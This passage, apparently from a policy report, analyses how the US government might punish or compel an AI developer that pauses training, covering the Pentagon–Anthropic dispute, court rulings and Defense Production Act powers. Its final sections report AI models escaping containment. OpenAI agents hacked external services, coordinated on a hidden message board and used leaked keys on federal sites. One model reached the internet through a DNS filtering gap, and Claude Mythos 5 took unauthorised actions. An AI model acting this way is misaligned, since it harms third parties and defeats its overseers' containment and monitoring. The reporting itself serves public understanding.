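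That calculation is changing, because the Pentagon is making suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth ordered programme managers to buy AI systems whose components can be swapped at commercial speed. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its staff portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). When the May agreements were announced, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (DefenseScoop, 2026, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*). He was drawing a lesson from the dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers under contract also means the Pentagon has less need to make any one of them promise to keep developing new models.

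If all the suppliers froze their next models together, the Pentagon could fall back on the open-source models in Michael's list, which it can keep using whatever their developers decide. But the published agreements would not require any supplier to abandon the freeze.

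## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. This is the clearest example of the Pentagon punishing a developer for refusing partly on safety grounds. It is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a pause, because Anthropic kept developing models and announced a new one, Mythos, a month later.

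### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let military customers use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. The bans were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

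In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's staff portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

Anthropic had different kinds of reasons for keeping the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without human involvement. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was political. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he warned that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture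 of anyone's life. Only the argument about weapons resembles a developer's reason for a safety pause.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have restricted the armed forces little in practice. Parnell objected to a supplier setting them. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, he wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams.

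Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who negotiated with Amodei, gave a more concrete reason. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as an "approval role" in military operations. An officer would have good reason to dislike having to make such a call in the middle of an attack.

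Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question had made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

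### The ultimatum and the punishment

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

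Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei also promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to. The Pentagon could have accepted and ended the matter as an ordinary commercial disagreement.

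At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during those months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it.

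Many agencies acted before anyone had prepared a legal justification. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff told one another to cancel everything with Anthropic. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders. On Monday 2 March, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and a senior defence official confirmed it on 5 March in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It's Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

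In a memorandum on 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and their reach over contractors

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth made a separate designation under each of two statutes, so the company had to fight in two courts.

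| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Main safeguards | Written finding that milder measures are not reasonably available; explanation to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials can postpone in urgent cases |
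| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, 25 September 2026 |

A designation under § 3252 bars a company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons, either directly or as a subcontractor. It does not cover equipment that a contractor uses in its own business. For example, an aircraft manufacturer could not build Claude into targeting software for the Air Force, but it could use Claude to plan work on civilian airliners.

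Hegseth's post claimed a much wider ban than the formal designation. Anthropic told its customers that the designation applied only to using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and government lawyers later conceded that no law supported the wider ban. But many companies were unwilling to take the risk. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

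### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation.

Three appeal judges in Washington took a different view of the designation under the 2018 law, refusing on 8 April to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness". The two courts' decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

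Former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the punishment would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse of AI. Discouraging that debate matters for a pause because a company's own engineers would probably be the first to call for one.

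In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly, and that being stubborn in a negotiation does not make a company an adversary. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures before declaring them unavailable. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, had done so instead.

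The Pentagon's technical case had changed by then. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government did not contest this, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that many suppliers of computer systems could attempt the same.

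The judge concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also ruled that they should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. He added that the Pentagon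 cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

The majority also accepted Hegseth's reason for excluding Claude entirely, that examining every contractor's use of it would have been slow and uncertain. They ruled that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had later argued its case to the Pentagon and lost. In their view, Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term he considered essential, not to punish it for speech.

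Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage" and so should cover only deceptive acts. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because Congress defined the risk more broadly in 2018 than in the older law. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The courts disagree much more directly about why officials acted. Michael's memorandum is good evidence for Lin's view, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. The appeal judges can point to the ultimatum, which was about a contract term. Anthropic's refusal to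 accept that term probably caused the break, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group, criticised the September ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, noting that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from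 the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law going into December, while Lin's ruling protected its other federal business.

### How firm the punishment was

Officials kept using Anthropic's models, partly because they could not replace them quickly. In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, Fortune reported. Its 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, but that month it still expected the transition to continue until October.

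Some agencies also wanted the company's next model. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and offered it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to press reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA were already starting to use the model. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic's products a security risk the month before.

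Lin took these dealings as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The dealings also suggest that a developer is harder to punish when it has something the security agencies cannot easily get elsewhere. That would help a company that paused while in the lead, at least for a while. But Anthropic regained officials' attention with a new model, and a company that had stopped training would have no new model to offer.

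Anthropic also softened the effects by offering to keep Claude available for as long as the Pentagon needed during a transition. A developer that considered its deployed model dangerous could not make the same offer, and Trump had threatened criminal consequences for a supplier that failed to cooperate.

### Essential and dangerous at once

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security. Lin agreed that the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the claim that officials feared the company. Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for another six months while forbidding its contractors to do so.

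The government came closest to answering this at the May hearing, where its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust and said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government could coherently value the model while considering its maker unreliable, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more it has to fear from that supplier changing its terms.

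Her answer gives much weaker support to the claim that Anthropic might corrupt its own models. If officials had believed that, forcing the company to supply Claude would have been a strange remedy, because they would have been installing software from a company they suspected of sabotage and had given a reason to resent them.

Swingle's argument would also apply to some pauses. An official who worries that a supplier will impose new conditions might worry just as much that it will withhold its next model. But the Pentagon's use of several suppliers would ease that worry.

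### Whether a pause would bring the same response

People who expect the government to punish a pause can cite Hegseth's conduct at the February meeting. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, yet gave the company three days to drop its limits. Like Anthropic, a developer that paused would be asking officials to accept its judgement about what its technology could safely do. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon did much more than find another supplier. Lin thought it wanted to make a public example of the company, and such an example can frighten firms considering quite different precautions.

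The comparison with a training pause is weaker because Anthropic had restricted how the Pentagon could use a product it already had. Hegseth and Trump both complained that a company was trying to control military decisions, which a pause would not do. The Pentagon had also tolerated Anthropic's two limits for about two years, so even a restriction on military use did not automatically bring punishment. It accepted some restrictions from OpenAI as well.

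The risk to a company that pauses depends partly on which court better understood the officials' motives. If Lin was right, a firm that stopped quietly and told the government first would face less danger than one whose chief executive criticised the administration in the newspapers. If the appeal judges were right, publicity matters less than whether the pause breaks a term the Pentagon considers essential. No published agreement requires a supplier to keep developing new models, so on the appeal judges' view an ordinary training pause would be fairly safe.

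The two laws would also treat a pause differently. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, a pause announced in advance is almost the opposite of covert sabotage. The 2018 law gives less protection, because the majority held that good intentions do not matter. Even so, officials would have to show a risk that the company might manipulate a product to deny its function, and declining to build a new product does not obviously fit that description. The majority worried that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour in each new version, but a company that has stopped training produces none. A government lawyer could answer that a paused developer leaves the Pentagon with the sort of ageing system that Katsas said it cannot rely on.

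The September ruling would make withdrawing a deployed model much riskier for a developer. Michael had feared that Anthropic would make its software stop working, and a developer that recalled a model for safety reasons would be openly doing that. The developer could argue that it was protecting the troops who used the model, but under the majority's reading, that motive would not exempt it from the definition of a supply-chain risk.

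Future Pentagon contracts could also require suppliers to deliver new models. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If those demands included a delivery schedule, a supplier would have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to agree to the schedule and, later, whether to stop a training run.

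## Whether the law lets the government order a company to resume

No published contract requires a developer to keep training, so officials would need a statute to force a company to end a pause. They would most likely turn to the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. It gives the government a well-established power to buy an existing product ahead of other customers and a less certain power to take control of computers. Officials could stretch its wording to cover a halted training run, but no court has approved anything similar, and a company would have good arguments against that reading.

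### The parts of the Defense Production Act

Title I gives the president the power to compel companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can make a company put a defence order ahead of its other work, and make anyone capable of filling such an order accept it. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence.

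Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes priority orders as routine in defence buying, including for software. The government has used its allocation power much less often. During the Korean War it used that power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and during the pandemic two administrations used the Defense Production Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies.

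Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, buy goods in advance or subsidise production, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Congress set aside $1 billion for the act in 2025, and according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), much of it is going to energy, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. Officials could offer a paused developer money to resume, but the developer could decline. The sums would have to be large to tempt a company such as Anthropic, which was valued at $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026).

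Title VII lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The requirement covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

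A president could revive the reporting requirement with a new order. A developer that stopped a large training run would then probably have to tell the government, but the requirement would not oblige it to resume. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements with industry, and companies that join one get a defence against antitrust claims. If officials approved, developers might use such an agreement to slow down together.

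### Whether the act is in force

The Defense Production Act was in force on 6 December 2026, with five days left to run. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The defence act of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

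Congress last extended the Defense Production Act in a stopgap spending law, which moved the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). Congress had not passed a successor by 30 November, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted Senator Mike Rounds predicting another stopgap until February or March. Congress would probably extend the act in the same law, as it did in September. If it let the act lapse, the president could not issue new orders under Title I until Congress revived it.

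H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the act to September 2031 but narrow the government's power to compel companies, allowing priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April. The limit would be modest in practice, because the president can declare a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service noted that no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

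### Delivering a model that already exists

The government's case is easiest when it wants a model that is already on sale. A priority order would put its requests to Claude ahead of everyone else's, and Rozenshtein regards that power as well established. A company that had paused training would have little reason to resist, since it could fill the order without resuming training.

The law is less clear when officials want the same model on different terms, as they did in February. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were part of the service, and that Claude without them was a product it didn't sell. The government could have replied that only the contract would change, or relied on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions"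 as the president chose.

Charlie Bullock, who has also analysed how the act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, were more critical, calling the threat an attempt to make a private company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". That describes forced retraining, but Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon more likely wanted Anthropic to drop limits in its contract. Jennifer Huddleston, a Cato Institute scholar, objected more broadly that the Pentagon's threats were an overstep by the executive branch.

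The case is harder if a company pauses by withholding a finished model after a bad safety test. Commerce Department rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) let a supplier refuse an order for "an item not supplied", or for something it makes only for its own use and has filled no orders for in the past two years. A model that only the company's employees have used seems to qualify. If the company has sold some access to selected partners, it must accept government orders up to the amount it sold.

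These exemptions would not be a firm defence, because the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway. The company would then have to argue that the act itself does not apply to products it has chosen not to sell.

### Handing over computing capacity

The act lets a president allocate "facilities", among other things, and a data centre is a natural example. Cloud providers already rent out computers, so an order for them would closely resemble an order for any existing service. The AI Action Plan proposes agreements on priority computing in an emergency, which would achieve much the same with the companies' consent.

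A developer that owns its data centre could argue that it uses the machines only for its own work, but that argument is weaker if the developer has rented some of them out. A company that had sold a tenth of its capacity to others over the past two years would have to accept government orders for about that share of its capacity, unless the Commerce Department demanded more.

For the rest, officials would need the allocation power, and the main precedent is the Korean War controls on metals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president must also find a material to be scarce and essential to national defence. The statute attaches this condition to control over a material's general distribution in the market. The condition would apply if the government tried to ration AI chips across the country, but perhaps not if it took over one idle data centre.

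### Restarting a halted training run

To restart a training run, the government would have to argue that the act covers training. Its strongest textual support is the act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein raised this argument about forced retraining, but it applies equally well to training a successor model. The government could call the next model the critical technology item and order the developer to accept a contract to develop it.

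The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also read the act broadly, maintaining that the government can use it to make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. In March 2020, Trump invoked the act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a ventilator maker, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused.

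James Baker, formerly chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, disputes the agencies' reading. He wrote that any intent by Congress to compel companies to make unfamiliar products "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports him. Courts applying it expect clear words from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that the Defense Production Act explicitly authorises some compulsion, which makes it a better basis than the tariff law. Rozenshtein accepts that point, but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products.

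A developer would also have a more practical argument, based on the delivery date that a priority order must include. The rules forbid a supplier to accept an order it cannot fill on time and require it to offer the earliest date it can meet instead. A company that had stopped because it did not understand its model could name a date that left time for the safety work, and officials would struggle to prove that the work could be done faster.

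The nearest precedent for a restart order comes from the meat industry. In April 2020, after coronavirus outbreaks had closed several slaughterhouses, Trump used the Defense Production Act to give his agriculture secretary authority to keep meat plants running. Many plants reopened. When workers' families later sued, a federal appeals court found in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022) that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never told the company it had to. The episode suggests that officials can end a safety shutdown without a binding order, at least when the companies also want to reopen, but it does not show that officials could have forced an unwilling company to do so.

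Courts have disagreed about whether the government can force technology companies to write software. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Another, in California, ordered Apple to help with a different phone, but the FBI found another way in and dropped the case. Both cases arose under the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that gives courts no general power to compel production. The Defense Production Act would give the government a firmer basis.

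The company might add a free-speech claim. Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining could compel a company to express values it rejects, although the law is unsettled. That claim looks weaker against an order to resume a training run the company designed itself, because the government would not be dictating what the model expresses.

| Order | Wording the government could use | Company's best argument | Nearest precedent | Likely outcome |
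|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a model on sale | Defence orders "take priority" | Its usage limits are part of the product | Routine orders, including for software | Government gets access; terms uncertain |
| Hand over computers | President may allocate "facilities" | It uses the machines only for its own work | Korean War controls on metals | Government probably wins against a cloud provider; uncertain against a developer |
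| Restart a training run | "Services" include development | Congress did not clearly authorise forced research | Ventilators and meat plants in 2020, neither tested in court | Company probably wins |

An existing contract could change the last row. If a developer had promised the Pentagon its next model by a certain date, officials could order the company to put that contract ahead of its other work, which is the most familiar use of the act. They would not need to compel a new contract. The company could still say that the model was not safe to finish, but it could no longer argue that it had never offered the product.

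### Emergency powers and seizure

A president who thought the Defense Production Act too weak might try to seize the company's property. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

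The Defense Production Act at the time let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought the procedures were too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president who seized an AI laboratory would have even less support from the act than Truman had.

Two other laws contain older powers to take over plants. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but only for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. A general-purpose model would not easily meet that condition. The second law lets the government take over factories in wartime or when war is imminent, so it would be a much more serious threat to a developer during a conflict with China. Even then, a court would have to decide whether it covers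 research, because it refers to manufacturing plants and products. The Constitution would also require the government to pay for property it took.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a weak basis for ordering a company to resume AI research. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can control dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Officials could cite China's progress as the threat and a developer's foreign shareholders as the interest. But the Supreme Court found that the act did not authorize the president's emergency tariffs, and it is unlikely to find that the act authorizes him to order research.

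If the government took over a laboratory, it would still need people to run it. Truman's commerce secretary asked the steel companies' presidents to keep managing the mills. The Defense Production Act provides for a reserve of industry executives who can enter government service, but they are volunteers. Officials could also hire willing researchers or pay another developer to continue the project, and neither would require an order to the company that had stopped.

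### Researchers, courts and time

The act's power over contracts excludes "contracts of employment", so a president could perhaps order a company to resume a run but could not use that power to order its engineers to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, also protects them. Some would probably leave if they thought the model dangerous, and those who stayed could work slowly. A large training run depends on many small judgements about data, faults and settings, so officials would find it hard to tell reluctance from ordinary difficulty.

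Open refusal would be riskier for executives, because wilfully disobeying an order under Title I can bring a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Bullock therefore expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which it can do within days. The act also protects companies that obey from claims for damages, so a developer could not easily justify refusing by citing the risk of customer lawsuits.

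Even a fast case may outlast a short pause. The Supreme Court decided the steel case unusually quickly, 55 days after Truman's order. Anthropic won its first injunction in California 17 days after filing, but waited more than six months for a final ruling from the appeals court in Washington. If a company obeyed the order while it waited, a two-week pause would be over before any judge ruled, and winning later would do little for the company. If a judge suspended the order at once, the company could finish a six-month pause while the government appealed.

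The run might also produce little that officials could use. The Pentagon would have to decide whether to trust a model that its makers had called unsafe, that came from a team that had lost some of its staff, and that might still have the fault that caused the pause. Officials could probably get a better model sooner from a competitor, unless the paused company was far ahead.

The act may be more useful as a threat. Rozenshtein argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and Baker had similarly argued that unused powers gave the government leverage. But Anthropic did not give way, and Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation. Officials may have doubted that an order would survive a legal challenge, or preferred punishing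 the company to depending on it.

Using the act this way could also weaken its political support. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. The unanimous committee vote in April suggests that the threat alone did not shatter that consensus. An actual order to restart a dangerous training run would strain it more, especially while the act depends on extensions of a few months.

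### Powers in the 2026 bills

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could slow training itself. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

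These powers would let officials stop or slow development, but none would let them order a developer to resume. The MONITOR Act could prolong the effects of a pause, because a company that had repaired its model and finished training would still need government approval to release it.

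## How the government responded to real pauses and calls to slow in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and OpenAI restarted when it judged its own safeguards ready. Company leaders and staff also asked the government to help slow the whole industry, but the Trump administration offered no such help in its public replies. The three pauses are the most direct evidence of how officials treat a developer that stops. But they were short and partial, and the companies disclosed two of them only after the main stop had ended.

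### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was measuring how well the models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the AI agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

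The second reason for the pause was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Forlini noted that this policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it developed further protections. So OpenAI was partly keeping an earlier promise, which officials could have read long before the pause.

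Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then checked each job separately. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, but other research and work on customer products continued.

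It is unclear when the two-week halt began. Condon dates the first halt to July, but TechSpot noted that OpenAI never gave a start date. Officials who learned of the two-week halt from the August announcement could not have objected while it was under way, though OpenAI may have told some officials privately.

The new safeguards may slow research more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. With a fixed supply of computers, that would leave about a sixth less computing for the work itself, equivalent to losing two months a year. The overhead varied widely between jobs and did not apply to all research. Still, an official who wanted to keep American developers at full speed would have had more reason to object to the monitoring than to the pause.

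The slowdown kept Astra from customers, including any agency that wanted it, for less than a month after the August announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) mentioned the launch in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

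### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic at first said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's because its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 19 August 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

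The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model continued to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, says a review of more than 141,000 test runs found three escapes. It also says Anthropic suspended non-essential training, so this pause was partial too.

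The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, so it had little left to take from the company as a penalty for pausing. The government's treatment of Anthropic in August is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a supplier in good standing that paused.

The two companies' pauses that summer may have overlapped, which would be the closest leading developers have come to a joint pause. Neither company published dates precise enough to show whether they did. Both companies also continued some work. Before Anthropic disclosed its pause, Axios wrote of both companies that "neither is stopping".

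### OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during training. The company had given it a search task to complete using an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used that gap to contact a public chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

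OpenAI first stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and staging further attacks on the system to look for others. 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running.

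OpenAI announced this wider pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case they used access keys found online to collect government data, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. In its incident report, the company attributed the pause to the escape of 20 September rather than to the incidents on federal websites.

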